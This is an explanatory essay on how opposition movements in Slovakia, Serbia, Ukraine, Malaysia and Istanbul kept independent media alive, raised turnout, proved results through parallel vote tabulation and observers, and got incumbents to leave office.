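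According to a press-freedom statement carried by IFEX (1998), thousands of people, including opposition politicians, protested outside the Markíza station and in 18 cities and towns. Markíza broadcast the rallies live for two days despite the ban on private campaign broadcasts, and the broadcasting council fined it about $120,000. Nobody had proved that Mečiar's allies were behind the takeover, which grew out of a real ownership dispute, but the courts had settled that dispute suspiciously quickly. After the election, a deputy from Mečiar's party blamed the affair for the party's poor result, The Slovak Spectator reported, though he may have found this easier than blaming the government's record.

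### A network that was hard to switch off

Serbia's independent stations were much weaker. The best known, the Belgrade radio station B92, lost its frequency four times under Milošević. The government lifted the first two bans, in 1991 and 1996, within days because of protests at home and abroad. During the 1999 NATO bombing, it instead replaced the station's management. The staff refused to work for the new managers and later returned to the air on a frequency leased from Studio B, a Belgrade television station. Police broke into Studio B at 2.30 a.m. on 17 May 2000, silencing it, B92 and a third station, according to the Belgrade Centre for Human Rights' *Urgent Announcement* (2000).

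Within a day, B92's journalists were sending their news by internet and satellite to local stations, which rebroadcast it around the country. By B92's own account, at least 60 per cent of the population could receive its news this way, though far fewer may have listened.

The local stations belonged to ANEM, a network B92 had helped to found. In April 1998, when it had 16 television and 30 radio stations, ANEM made its first joint television broadcast. According to Serbian Digest's *A Net With a Hole*, the broadcast went out to about two million viewers and consisted largely of sport and series such as *The Cosby Show*. A month later, according to Serbian Digest, the government refused permits to nearly all the stations. Many kept broadcasting without permits, so the authorities always had a legal excuse to close them.

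The Serbian government did shut down stations, but it took effort. In March 2000 several hundred people gathered to stop police from removing one station's transmitter, and the police waited until the crowd had gone home before breaking in. About 2,000 people demonstrated against the closure in the small town of Požega, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Broadcast Outlet Forced Off the Air as Pressure Mounts on Independent Media* (2000). Silencing dozens of small stations took dozens of raids, and each raid could start a protest in a previously quiet town. Foreign governments also helped. The United States put up transmitters around Serbia's borders to carry Voice of America and the BBC (Cevallos, *Whither the Bulldozer?*, 2001).

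### A rich owner, a promise to investors and a foreign company

Ukraine's Channel 5 survived mainly because of its owner. Petro Poroshenko, a confectionery magnate and member of parliament allied with Yushchenko, acquired it in 2003. It reached perhaps a third of the country, mostly in the cities. After a poisoning disfigured Yushchenko's face in September 2004, Channel 5 reported his side, while larger channels suggested he had eaten or drunk something bad. In October a court froze the station's bank accounts and its journalists went on hunger strike, but it was still broadcasting at the time of the run-off.

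The news website Ukrainska Pravda had a much smaller audience, since few Ukrainians were online, but many of its readers were journalists and activists, who could pass its stories on. Its founder, Georgiy Gongadze, was murdered in 2000, and secret recordings seemed to implicate President Kuchma.

In Malaysia the government had promised not to censor the internet. *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Diffusion* (Miner 2011) traces the promise to 1996, when Prime Minister Mahathir wanted foreign technology companies to invest in a new high-tech zone. Newspapers still needed permits, and critical ones lost theirs. Websites needed no permit, so Malaysiakini, founded in 1999, could publish what the newspapers left out. The opposition party PAS also ran a news site. In late 2007 someone posted a video of a well-connected lawyer apparently arranging the appointment of senior judges, and it got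 millions of views within days.

Najib's government kept the promise less faithfully. In 2015 it blocked Sarawak Report, a website that the journalist Clare Rewcastle Brown ran from London, which had published documents about the billions missing from the state investment fund. A month before the 2018 election, parliament made spreading "fake news" punishable by up to six years in prison. People could still copy articles into private WhatsApp groups, where false rumours also spread. A reader in Kuala Lumpur could forward a story to relatives in a village where everyone else watched government-friendly television. In a 2017 survey of internet users by Oxford's Reuters Institute, about half of the Malaysians got news through WhatsApp.

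By 2019 businessmen close to Erdoğan owned most of Turkey's large newspapers and news channels. The main exception on television was Fox TV, which had an American owner and a popular, critical evening news programme. Halk TV, a smaller channel, was close to İmamoğlu's party. İmamoğlu had been the mayor of an outlying district and few people in the rest of the city knew him, so he relied heavily on street visits and social media. During his few weeks as mayor between the two votes, he had the city council's meetings streamed online. A week before the rerun he debated Yıldırım on live television, in the country's first such debate in 17 years. This allowed him to reach people who never watched opposition channels.

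### How many votes can an independent outlet move?

It is hard to tell from the five contests alone how many votes these outlets won for the opposition, because people who watched Channel 5 or read Malaysiakini probably already disliked the government. To measure the effect, researchers need access to vary for reasons unrelated to politics, and two studies found such variation.

The first study, *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya 2011), examines Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. NTV had taken over much of its transmitter network from a Soviet educational channel, so a town's reception depended largely on old engineering decisions. After adjusting for measurable differences between places, such as size and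 income, the study could treat the remaining variation in reception as close to random.

Access to NTV cut the vote for Unity, the government party, by an estimated 8.9 percentage points, a large effect given that Unity won only about 23 per cent nationally. The estimates also show that access raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. NTV may have put some people off voting for the government without winning them over to the opposition. Whatever the reason, an independent channel can help the opposition without raising turnout.

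The effect was probably larger than it would have been for an established ruling party, because Unity was only a few months old and had few loyal voters. NTV was more like Markíza than B92, since it was a big professional broadcaster whose owner backed a rival group of powerful politicians. It lost its independence in 2001, when a state-controlled gas company took it over.

The second study is about Malaysia's 2008 election, when the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority but stayed in power. Miner (2015), in *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion*, matched internet addresses to places to estimate how fast access had grown in each area since 2004. Companies connect prosperous urban areas first, and these may have been turning against the government anyway, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Miner therefore used each district's distance from the main fibre-optic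 cables. Distant districts cost more to connect, but distance should not otherwise affect how their voters change their minds.

Internet access accounted for 6.6 points of the swing against the ruling coalition, or nearly half of it. The 2011 draft had put the share at about a third, so the size depends on the method of analysis. Some checks in the draft support the estimate. For example, distance from the cables did not predict swings before the internet arrived. But districts near the cables could have been changing in ways that the data on ethnicity, income and population density missed. The estimate also covers the whole internet, including blogs and YouTube, so we can't tell from it how much Malaysiakini mattered.

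### Why national reach can mislead

Miner's draft also models when a government benefits from controlling television. In the model, the government can bribe a mainstream media company to hide a scandal but cannot bribe websites. The bribe has to match what the company would earn by publishing. If the company publishes, it gets all the offline audience and shares the online audience equally with the websites, so it earns *a*(1 − Φ/2), where *a* is the total revenue from the story and Φ is the share of voters who are online. The bribe is therefore 0.9*a* when 20 per cent are online and 0.8*a* when 40 per cent are, so at first the spread of the internet makes television cheaper to control.

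The bribe stops being worth paying when most districts have a majority of voters online. Suppose a country has nine equally large districts, with 90 per cent of voters online in the four cities and 30 per cent in the five rural districts. About 57 per cent of voters nationally can read about the scandal, but the government still wins five of the nine districts. Malaysia in 2008 was rather like this, with 56 per cent of the population online, mostly in the cities, and an electoral map that gave rural areas extra seats.

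The model assumes that people without the internet never hear the news, which underestimates the opposition's reach because people talk to one another. It also assumes that everyone with a connection will read about the scandal, which is too optimistic. Still, it helps explain why WhatsApp and village relatives mattered in 2018. The opposition already had the cities' support and needed to get its message into districts where Malaysiakini had few readers.

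### Did the turnout campaigns work?

Slovakia's civic groups started the best-documented turnout campaign, OK '98, in early 1998. It was officially non-partisan, but its founding statement referred to "a deep distrust in our government", according to The Slovak Spectator's *Voter education programs becoming increasingly partisan*. One of its nearly 60 projects, Rock Volieb, was modelled on the American campaign Rock the Vote. Rock Volieb held concerts across the country, handed out 300,000 stickers and showed its advertisements before every screening of the *X-Files* film. Other volunteers marched through towns and villages for two weeks, talking to voters.

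About 80 per cent of first-time voters took part in the election. According to International IDEA's *Engaging the Electorate*, the figure in 1994 was about 60 per cent. The Wilson Center's *Slovakia's Elections*, which summarises a talk given a month after the election, reports that fewer than 25 per cent of 18- to 25-year-olds voted in 1994. The 60 per cent figure is more believable, since roughly three-quarters of all Slovak voters took part that year.

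International IDEA attributes the increase directly to OK '98. Expected turnout among first-time voters did climb from around 55 per cent in the summer to 73 per cent in the last three weeks, during the concerts. But the Markíza protests also happened in those weeks, and interest normally rises as an election approaches. In a survey afterwards, 54 per cent of respondents said they hadn't noticed the campaign.

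These young voters did not decide the election either. At most 380,000 people could vote for the first time. Raising their turnout by 20 points would add about 76,000 votes, or a little over 2 per cent of the total. Even if all those votes went to the opposition, they would be worth three or four seats, and the opposition had 17 more seats than it needed.

The Serbian result was much closer. By the revised official count of about 4.9 million ballots, Koštunica would have missed an outright majority if roughly 24,000 of his voters had stayed home. Otpor ("Resistance"), a student movement founded in 1998, had been trying to get people who might stay home to vote. It claimed more than 70,000 activists and put its clenched-fist symbol and the slogan "He's finished" up across the country, once pasting tens of thousands of posters in dozens of towns within an hour. When police kept confiscating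 its leaflets, Otpor announced a new delivery and let them seize a pile of empty boxes in front of journalists. A second campaign, "It's time", brought in dozens of other groups and put on concerts.

Turnout passed 70 per cent, and LSE's *The history of Serbia's youth protests illustrates the importance of learning* puts it at 86 per cent among people aged 18 to 29. If that figure comes from a survey, it is probably too high, because people tend to say they voted when they didn't. Otpor was new since earlier elections, but the opposition also had a new candidate, and the country had lost another war.

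Ukraine's Pora ("It's time") got its methods and some of its training from Otpor. Turnout in the repeat of the 2004 run-off was about 77 per cent, only slightly above the roughly 75 per cent in the 1999 run-off, so Pora can't have added many voters overall, though it may have raised turnout among the young. Official turnout in the original 2004 run-off was higher, but fraud inflated it. Pora probably mattered more for the protests that followed that run-off.

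Much of the argument that all three campaigns made a difference comes from people who took part in them. Pavol Demeš, a leading figure in OK '98, co-edited one of the main collections on the subject (Forbrig and Demeš, *Reclaiming Democracy*), and a leader of Pora co-wrote its chapter on Ukraine. Participants know best what happened, but they are not the best judges of how much the campaigns mattered.

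İmamoğlu's campaign in Istanbul was aimed instead at Erdoğan's supporters. Its strategist, Ateş İlyas Başsoy, told party workers in a handbook called the *Book of Radical Love* to ignore Erdoğan and love the people who loved him. İmamoğlu visited mosques and markets, embraced people who told him they would vote for Yıldırım, and avoided insulting the president. Turnout was about the same in both votes, so the campaign cannot have worked by changing it. It may have persuaded AKP supporters, as İmamoğlu won 28 of the city's 39 districts in the rerun, including religiously conservative Fatih. But he had campaigned in much the same way before the March vote, so his style alone can't explain his much bigger win in June. His style probably made it easier for AKP voters to punish their own party for the annulment of the March result.

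### Persuading people, or showing them they were not alone

The oppositions had less need to persuade voters where most already wanted change. In Slovakia, polls had shown for more than a year that the opposition would win if people turned out, according to the Wilson Center. Serbian surveys repeatedly found that most people wanted a change, but many of them had stopped voting. Meyers explains in *Vreme Je! It's Time! Mobilization and Voting for Regime Change* that, after more than seven votes in seven years, these people had concluded that the government would cheat and that the opposition was no better. Bunce and Wolchik write in *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries* that people in competitive authoritarian regimes who dislike the ruler generally have little reason to vote for an opposition that seems unable to win.

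These people needed to see that others were going to vote, and more news about Milošević's failings would not have done much for them. A poster on every street may work better than an excellent radio programme, because everyone who sees it knows that the neighbours have seen it too. The live broadcasts from outside Markíza probably had a similar effect. A private message about a scandal can change someone's mind, but it doesn't show how many other people agree.

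Malaysia and Istanbul were different, because there the oppositions had to win over people who had voted for the incumbent. Malaysian turnout fell slightly, from about 85 per cent in 2013 to 82 per cent in 2018, while the ruling coalition's share of the vote dropped from 47 to about 34 per cent. Many of its voters must have switched. Online reports about the missing billions presumably helped, although polls suggested that voters cared more about the cost of living, which they knew about from their own spending.

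Winning doesn't seem to have required a minimum audience. Markíza had half of all viewers, while Serbia's opposition had only local stations and a satellite feed. But in every case some outlet kept reaching the cities until election day, and people there could spread the news further. In Armenia the leading independent television station, A1+, lost its licence in 2002, and the incumbents' candidates won in 2003 and 2008. Television alone doesn't explain those results, since Armenia's rulers were also willing to use force. Many oppositions have lost despite having better access to the media than Koštunica had.

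The Serbian campaign may also have mattered after the polls closed. Otpor had spent months telling people that Milošević was finished, so when the election commission announced a second round, many were already inclined to think the commission was lying.

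## How did they prove who had won?

Serbs who suspected the election commission of lying still didn't know the true result. Losing parties often allege fraud, and soldiers, judges and foreign governments had no particular reason to believe the opposition. Opposition coalitions needed figures that other people could check. They got most of these figures from polling stations, where officials count a few hundred ballots at a time in front of witnesses, before anyone adds the results together.

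### From the ballot box to the national total

Cheating can begin with the register, the list of people entitled to vote. If it includes dead people or lists some voters twice, others can vote in their names. In *Spillover Effects of Observers in Ghana*, Zimmerman and Young describe this as a common but rarely studied kind of fraud. On election day, someone may pay or threaten voters, or stuff the box with marked ballots. After the polls close, officials can count ballots for the wrong candidate or reject valid ones.

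The officials then write the totals on a tally sheet, the signed record of the count at that station. The sheet goes to a district or regional office and from there to the capital, and someone can change the numbers at any stop. *Process and Results Verification for Transparency* (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a guide for citizen observers, warns that this fraud is hard to see. An observer at a regional office can't tell whether someone altered a sheet on its way there, and may miss one wrong number among the thousands a computer is adding up.

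Falsifying the total also takes fewer people. To add 200 votes at each of 1,000 polling stations, a ruler needs cooperative officials at every station, whereas one official in a regional office could add all 200,000 votes alone. But the stations' own tally sheets would then not add up to the official total.

Ballot stuffing can leave traces too. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* examined observers' records of the order in which officials counted ballots in a 2024 council election in the Russian town of Vlasikha. Ballots for different candidates normally come out of the box mixed together, so a very long run of identical votes suggests that someone put them in as a bundle.

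### Estimating the result from a sample

An opposition party or observer group can collect the counts from polling stations and add them up itself. Election specialists call this a parallel vote tabulation. It can cover every station or only a random sample, although *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), an explainer from the British public body WFD, uses the term only for tabulations based on samples.

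Brothers and colleagues trace the method to the Philippines in 1986, when a citizens' group organised 500,000 people to try to collect results from every polling station. Their count showed that Corazon Aquino had beaten President Ferdinand Marcos, although the election commission had Marcos ahead. Two years later, a Chilean group used results from only a sample of the country's 22,000 stations and correctly forecast that General Augusto Pinochet would lose a plebiscite on whether he should remain president.

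To draw a sample, organisers need a complete list of polling stations. NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* gives the example of Peru in 2001, which had 90,780 stations. The organisers wanted a sample of 1,020, or one in every 89. They put the list in random order, drew a number between 1 and 89, and got 54. They then took the 54th station and every 89th station after it.

A trained observer spends the whole day at each polling station in the sample, watches the officials count, and sends in the figures they announce. The organisers keep the list of stations secret until election day, since officials who knew it could behave well at those stations and cheat elsewhere. Staff at a data centre check the reports for mistakes. They then estimate each candidate's national share by dividing the candidate's votes in the sample by all the votes in the sample.

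The estimate will be slightly off, because a different random sample would have contained different stations. The margin of error is about

1.96 × (s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

where N is the number of polling stations in the country, n is the number in the sample, and s is the standard deviation of the candidate's share between stations, which is roughly how far a typical station differs from the average. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true share for 95 per cent of random samples. The last term reduces the margin when the sample covers much of the country, and makes it zero when it covers every station.

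Suppose a country has 8,000 stations, about as many as Serbia had in 2020, and observers cover 500 of them. If s is 12 percentage points, s/√n is 12/22.4, or 0.54 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.05, and the last term, 0.97, brings this down to 1.02. So if the sample puts the challenger on 52 per cent, the true figure is probably between 51 and 53. In a two-candidate race, every point the challenger loses goes to the incumbent, so the margin of error for the lead between them is twice as large, about 2 points. (The formula treats stations as equal in size. Brothers and colleagues give a more complicated version for stations of different sizes.)

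WFD points out that the margin of error depends mostly on how much the vote varies between stations. Brothers and colleagues compare the margins for the leading candidate in Ghana in 2012 (1.33 points) and Kenya in 2013 (2.68 points). Kenyan stations tended to give a candidate either about 95 per cent of the vote or about 5. If the 8,000 stations in the example were split equally between those extremes, s would be 45 points and the margin of error nearly 4.

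Organisers can easily overestimate how precise their samples are. In its chapter, NDI calculates that a sample in Peru would need 163,185 voters for a margin of 0.32 points at 99 per cent confidence. It divides this by 160 voters per station to get 1,020 stations. But people who vote at the same station tend to vote alike, so 160 of them provide much less information than 160 people chosen from across the country. If Peru's stations varied by 12 points, the true margin at that confidence level would have been about 1 point, three times the target. NDI acknowledges that a calculation based on stations gives a larger margin, but puts the real margin between the two.

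Missing reports can distort the estimate much more. Groups using the method for the first time receive about 75 per cent of their reports within three hours, according to NDI, and the missing ones come disproportionately from remote areas. Imagine a sample of 500 equally large stations in which the challenger has 55 per cent at 400 accessible stations and 35 per cent at 100 remote ones. His overall share is 51 per cent. If half of the remote stations don't report, the estimate rises to almost 53 per cent, an error that the formula would not reveal. Brothers and colleagues therefore tell organisers not to publish an estimate unless they have reports from essentially every station in the sample.

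### What a matching count can hide

A parallel vote tabulation can show that the official total doesn't match the counts at the polling stations. It cannot detect votes that were bought or cast under threat from an employer, because those ballots look like any others. It also cannot detect a padded register if the people voting under false names have the right papers. Observers may notice someone stuffing the ballot box if they are in the room, but not if they only collect tally sheets afterwards.

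An independent count that matches the official result may make an unfair election look respectable. Brothers and colleagues report that the main observer network in Zimbabwe worried about this before the 2013 election, so it decided to monitor voting at a sample of stations without publishing an estimate of the result. Its observers found that the authorities had turned away large numbers of urban voters, which a comparison of totals would have missed.

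Samples also can't settle very close elections. In Peru in 2000, an observer group's sample was enough to show that President Fujimori had not won the majority he needed to avoid a run-off, and the authorities eventually called one. But in Serbia's revised official count, Koštunica passed the same threshold by only 0.24 percentage points, much less than the margin of error in the example above.

The March 2019 race in Istanbul was even closer. İmamoğlu's final lead was about 0.16 points, in a city with some 31,000 ballot boxes. If results varied by 12 points from box to box, confirming a lead that small would have required a sample of about 23,000 boxes. An opposition that can reach that many may as well try to reach them all, as İmamoğlu's party did.

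### Who had the right to see the count?

In Serbia, Malaysia and Istanbul, the oppositions relied mainly on tally sheets from their own representatives, who had a legal right to attend the count. Serbian law let candidates appoint members to the boards that ran the polling stations, and these members could take away a copy of the tally sheet. The opposition had already used such copies when the authorities annulled its victories in the 1996 local elections, to convince an OSCE delegation that it had won.

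In 2000 the Democratic Opposition of Serbia had people at most of the country's roughly 10,000 polling stations. They sent in results by telephone, fax and car, and the coalition announced Koštunica's victory within hours of the polls closing, well before the election commission published a result. CeSID, an observer group whose offices police had closed before the election, also collected results. The authorities had refused to accredit its volunteers, so they stayed outside the stations and got figures from people who had been inside. CeSID's count had more authority because the group was not a party. But some of its sources were probably opposition members of the polling boards, so the two counts may not have been fully independent.

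Malaysia's opposition had to do a full count because it was fighting 222 separate contests. Voters cast ballots in about 29,000 rooms, or around 130 for each seat. If rooms within a seat varied by 12 points, a sample would need about half of them just to estimate one candidate's share to within 2 points. Brothers and colleagues generally advise against sampling in such elections.

Malaysian election regulations let each candidate send an agent to every count. After the count, the presiding officer had to record the votes on Form 14, sign it and give the agents copies. Opposition parties and allied volunteers trained thousands of agents to insist on signed copies. On election night they complained that some officers were refusing to sign, but enough forms arrived for Mahathir to announce that his alliance had won while the commission was still releasing results slowly. Agents could photograph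 the forms and send them to party headquarters within minutes, which had been impossible in Serbia in 2000.

Turkish parties nominate members of the committee at each ballot box, and their representatives can obtain a copy of the signed result. The 2017 constitutional referendum gave the opposition good reason to collect these copies. *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* describes how the government won narrowly amid reports of unstamped ballots and of officials keeping observers out of polling stations. Observers from the OSCE's election office also criticised a change in the rules on which ballots were valid.

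On the night of 31 March 2019, most broadcasters took their Istanbul figures from the state news agency, Anadolu. The agency stopped updating them late in the evening, with almost all the boxes counted and Yıldırım a few thousand votes ahead. Yıldırım declared victory. İmamoğlu went on camera repeatedly that night to read out totals from the tally sheets his party had collected, which showed him winning. The next morning the head of the Supreme Election Council confirmed that he was ahead by nearly 28,000 votes.

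Recounts reduced the lead to about 13,700 but didn't reverse it. When the council annulled the election in May, it relied mainly on a complaint that some ballot-box committees had unqualified chairs, not on a finding that Yıldırım had won more votes. The tally sheets had made the result hard to dispute, but they couldn't force the council to accept it. (Venezuela's opposition published most of the tally sheets in 2024 and still did not take office.)

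Independent observers in Slovakia had much weaker rights. Občianske oko, or Civic Eye, recruited about 1,700 volunteers, but the law did not guarantee them a place inside polling stations, and the central commission would not let them watch the count. Some local officials admitted them anyway. Parties could appoint members to the election commissions at every level, so the opposition had its own witnesses. Civic Eye may have discouraged fraud, but because the official count was honest, the Slovak election gives little evidence of whether it did.

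In 2004, Ukrainian law let candidates' representatives, journalists and foreign observers into polling stations, but not domestic civic groups. The country's largest observer organisation, the Committee of Voters of Ukraine, got around this by accrediting its members as correspondents for its own newspaper. They reported pressure on voters, people travelling between stations to vote several times, and officials expelling opposition representatives.

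The first figures that contradicted the official result of the Ukrainian run-off came from exit polls, which are surveys of voters leaving the polling station. One put Yushchenko about ten points ahead and another put him three to four points ahead, while the official count showed him losing by about three. NDI and WFD both treat exit polls as weaker evidence than station counts because people may refuse to answer or may lie, especially when they fear the government. In Ukraine some pollsters asked voters to put an anonymous form in a box, while others interviewed them face to face, and the two methods had given conflicting results in the first round. Yushchenko won the repeat vote by almost eight points, a margin between those in the two run-off polls.

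The turnout figures were more damaging to the official count. In Donetsk, Yanukovych's home region, reported turnout rose from about 78 per cent in the first round to about 97 per cent in the run-off three weeks later. That added roughly 700,000 ballots, while his official national lead was about 870,000. As *RED*, a paper on Russian election data, explains, manipulation often raises turnout and the incumbent's share together. Tally sheets alone would not have revealed the extra votes if officials had added them before filling in the sheets.

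This evidence did not establish exactly how many votes Yushchenko had won. Ukraine's Supreme Court concluded in December that the violations made it impossible to determine the voters' true choice, and it ordered a new run-off instead of declaring him the winner. The Serbian opposition had the tally sheets, so it could ask the authorities to recognise a specific result.

### Do observers reduce fraud?

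Observers often go where they expect trouble, so comparing the polling stations they visit with the rest can be misleading. Several researchers have avoided this by choosing stations at random. Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova, two of the economists behind the study of Russia's NTV channel, and their colleagues did this in Moscow during the December 2011 parliamentary election. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* describes how a civic group sent volunteers to 156 of the city's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. The organisers kept the locations secret from both officials and volunteers until the last possible moment.

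They had chosen the stations at random, so support for the ruling United Russia party should have been about the same at stations with and without observers. The 2013 paper estimates that the party's true share in Moscow was at least 11 percentage points below the official one, or about 36 per cent instead of 47, according to its abstract, reproduced on the elections blog Election Updates. The difference could be larger because the volunteers may have missed some of the cheating at their own stations.

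Another experiment during the same election, reported in *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016), found much smaller effects. It assigned 768 observers at random to polling stations in 21 Russian cities, and their presence changed turnout and the ruling party's vote only slightly. Officials in those cities may have stuffed fewer ballots than officials in Moscow, or they may have used methods that an observer in the room could not stop, such as pressure on voters at work.

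*Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (Callen and Long 2015) studied changes made after the count in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Afghan officials post a copy of each tally sheet outside the polling centre. Researchers photographed these sheets the morning after the election and compared them with the results the election commission put online about a month later. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed at 78 per cent of the roughly 340 voting rooms where the researchers had both versions. One posted sheet recorded votes for several candidates, but the version that reached Kabul showed no votes and had a different official's name on it.

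Callen and Long also tested whether a warning would reduce fraud at 471 polling centres. On election day, staff delivered letters to the managers of 238 centres, chosen at random, explaining that someone would photograph the tally sheets the next day and compare them with the final results. Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 8.1 per cent of the centres that received letters, compared with 18.9 per cent of the others. Politically powerful candidates averaged about 15 votes per room at centres that received letters and about 21 at the others, which suggests that the letters prevented some of the fraud in their favour.

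The study covered only relatively safe centres in provincial capitals, and the researchers could not photograph sheets that someone had already removed, perhaps to change the result. Their evidence that candidates with connections to election officials gained the most from altered totals disappears if they include three extreme cases, but the effect of the letters doesn't depend on that evidence. J-PAL's *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan* argues that photographing tally sheets is probably cheaper than traditional observation and easier for ordinary citizens to do on a large scale.

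### Where fraud goes when someone is watching

Observers at one polling station may cause fraud to move to another. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln tested for this during voter registration in Ghana in 2008. They randomly chose which constituencies would have observers, and then which registration centres in those constituencies the observers would visit. Registration grew less in constituencies with observers, so the observers seem to have prevented some false entries. But some false registration apparently moved to nearby centres without observers.

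*Electoral fraud or violence*, a study of Ghana's 2012 elections, found something similar on polling day. Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. But where one party dominated, it used its local network to move fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas, party activists moved violence instead, because that requires less organisation. In Afghanistan, by contrast, powerful candidates received about seven fewer votes at centres within a kilometre of a centre whose manager had received a letter. Officials may have thought that the researchers would photograph their sheets too.

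When a party moves fraud from observed polling stations to unobserved ones, comparing the two groups makes observers look more effective than they are. This displacement does much less harm to a parallel vote tabulation. If the sample is random and the observers prevent cheating where they are, the results from their stations still show roughly how people voted, and votes that a party adds elsewhere widen the gap between that estimate and the official total.

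A party with agents at nearly every polling station leaves officials fewer places to shift fraud to, but they can still cheat at the stations it cannot reach. In Serbia in 2000, the opposition's complaints focused on Kosovo, where it had few representatives and the election commission had credited Milošević with far more votes than seemed plausible. In Ukraine, officials in Donetsk created similar gaps in the opposition's coverage by expelling Yushchenko's representatives from polling stations.

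## Why did the incumbents give up office?

In each of the five contests, somebody whose help the incumbent needed either refused it or looked likely to. This took mass protest only in Serbia and Ukraine. Proof that a ruler had lost was not enough to make him leave, since Milošević and Kuchma still had the police, the army and the state broadcaster after the opposition had published its evidence.

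### Why a stolen election brings people into the streets

Most people who dislike an authoritarian ruler never protest, because protesting is dangerous and one more protester changes almost nothing. The danger depends largely on how many others turn up. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a one-in-two chance of arrest, while someone in a crowd of 500,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Many people would therefore join a large crowd but not a small one. But large crowds start small, and nobody can be sure that others will follow.

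Blatant electoral fraud makes people more confident that others will join a protest. It wrongs millions of voters on the same day, and they all know that the others have heard about it. They have also just learned from the vote how many of their neighbours want the ruler gone. Thompson and Kuntz (2005) point out in *More than Just the Final Straw* that the campaign leaves the opposition with a recognised leader and a network of volunteers and poll watchers, who can start organising protests the next morning.

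Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) models how the threat of such protest can deter a ruler from cancelling or rigging an election. Each citizen sees only a little of how the government is performing, so people find it hard to agree on when to rebel. Known election dates and rules solve this, because everyone can see when a ruler cancels a vote or openly rigs it. A ruler who expects a revolt in response may prefer to hold a fair election. Subtle fraud weakens the threat of revolt because people can't be sure it happened, but organisations that can measure and announce public discontent help restore that threat. Fearon also expects that a losing side that controls the army may prefer to fight, because the winners can't credibly promise to look after it once they are in office.

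An incumbent with 49 per cent of the vote is hardly less popular than one with 51, yet people care a great deal about who finished first. A related model helps explain why. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) treats an election purely as a public signal of the ruler's popularity, with a result that only protesters can enforce. If people will protest when they expect others to, and stay at home when they don't, the rule about who wins can settle whether they expect others to protest. In the model, a ruler can also fall whatever the rule says. Serbia had elements of both situations, since even the official count had Milošević well behind, and the dispute was about whether Koštunica needed a run-off.

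Earlier protests provide a rough test of the argument. Ukrainians had good reason to be angry in late 2000, when the recordings about Gongadze's murder came out. The opposition threatened to bring out 200,000 people but never managed more than 20,000 to 50,000, according to *Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006). After the stolen run-off in 2004, 100,000 people came on the first day and, by most estimates, nearly a million by the end of the week. Thompson and Kuntz mention a similar contrast in the Philippines. About two million people attended the funeral of the murdered opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983, but President Marcos stayed in power until he stole an election in 1986.

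These comparisons are imperfect. The Ukrainian opposition spent the years in between working out why its earlier protests had failed, and would probably have drawn a bigger crowd in 2004 for that reason alone. The argument also can't fully explain why anyone joins a crowd that already has 100,000 people. Joining is fairly safe by then, but staying home and letting the others win is just as safe. Thompson and Kuntz think that a sense of moral duty outweighed this calculation for many people.

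### Mečiar runs out of partners

Slovakia's opposition did not need protests to take office. Once the Party of the Democratic Left had refused to govern with Mečiar, no other party could give him a majority. A few days after the vote, he said goodbye on public television and sang a folk song about leaving. He had already accepted the count, and if he had tried to stay, the 93 opposition deputies could have dismissed his cabinet at any time.

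Mečiar had also taken some precautions against prosecution. When the president's term ended in March 1998, parliament failed to elect a successor, and some of the president's powers passed to Mečiar. He used them to grant an amnesty covering the 1995 kidnapping of the president's son, a crime in which investigators suspected the secret service. After the election he gave up his seat in parliament, which went to Ivan Lexa, the former head of that service. The seat gave Lexa immunity from prosecution until the new majority lifted it the following spring.

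### The police at Kolubara and in Belgrade

Milošević wanted a run-off on 8 October. The opposition refused to take part, against the advice of many Western politicians, and gave him until 3 p.m. on 5 October to concede. It also called a general strike, because demonstrations alone were unlikely to be enough. Milošević had outlasted three months of them in the winter of 1996–97.

Few people joined the strike at first, except at the Kolubara coal mines south of Belgrade, where some 7,000 miners stopped work on 29 September. The power station they supplied produced about half of Serbia's electricity. IWPR, an organisation that publishes local reporters, wrote that the station's output had already halved when General Nebojša Pavković, the army's chief of staff, came to the mine with military police in the early hours of 3 October. According to an eyewitness essay in Hoover Digest, he offered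 to double the miners' wages, which had fallen by as much as half since the war. The miners replied that they only wanted the government to recognise the election result. Salon's *Milosevic lashes out as his power disintegrates* (2000) reported about eight hours of rolling blackouts in Belgrade over the next two days.

By the night of 3 October many strikers had gone home, and the government sent in 30 busloads of police. The remaining miners telephoned people in nearby towns, and thousands came to defend the mine. The police had orders to disperse the crowd but stood in line uncertainly, and when three old men drove a tractor slowly towards them, they let it through. RFE/RL's *Balkan Report* (2000) quoted one of the commanders as saying, "I'm throwing my hat away and going home." Serbs could now see that the police might not carry out an order against a large crowd.

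The next day between half a million and 800,000 people filled central Belgrade. Many came in convoys from provincial towns and pushed through police roadblocks. The convoy from Čačak brought guns, a bulldozer, and trucks loaded with rocks. Protesters stormed the federal parliament and set fire to the state television building. The police fired tear gas, then withdrew or joined the crowd, and the confrontation was over by early evening. Two protesters died, one under a truck and the other of a heart attack.

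Zoran Đinđić, who had run Koštunica's campaign, said afterwards that police commanders had told the opposition the night before that they would receive orders to use force and would not carry them out. He also said that he hadn't entirely believed them. Other explanations don't depend on secret promises. Binnendijk and Marovic argue that Otpor, the student movement, had been winning over the police for months, largely by getting arrested. Police detained more than 2,000 of its activists between May and September, some 300 of them at least five times. The government called Otpor a terrorist organisation, but the officers who questioned its members found themselves talking to peaceful students and schoolchildren. (Ivan Marovic was one of Otpor's leaders, so he is describing his own strategy.)

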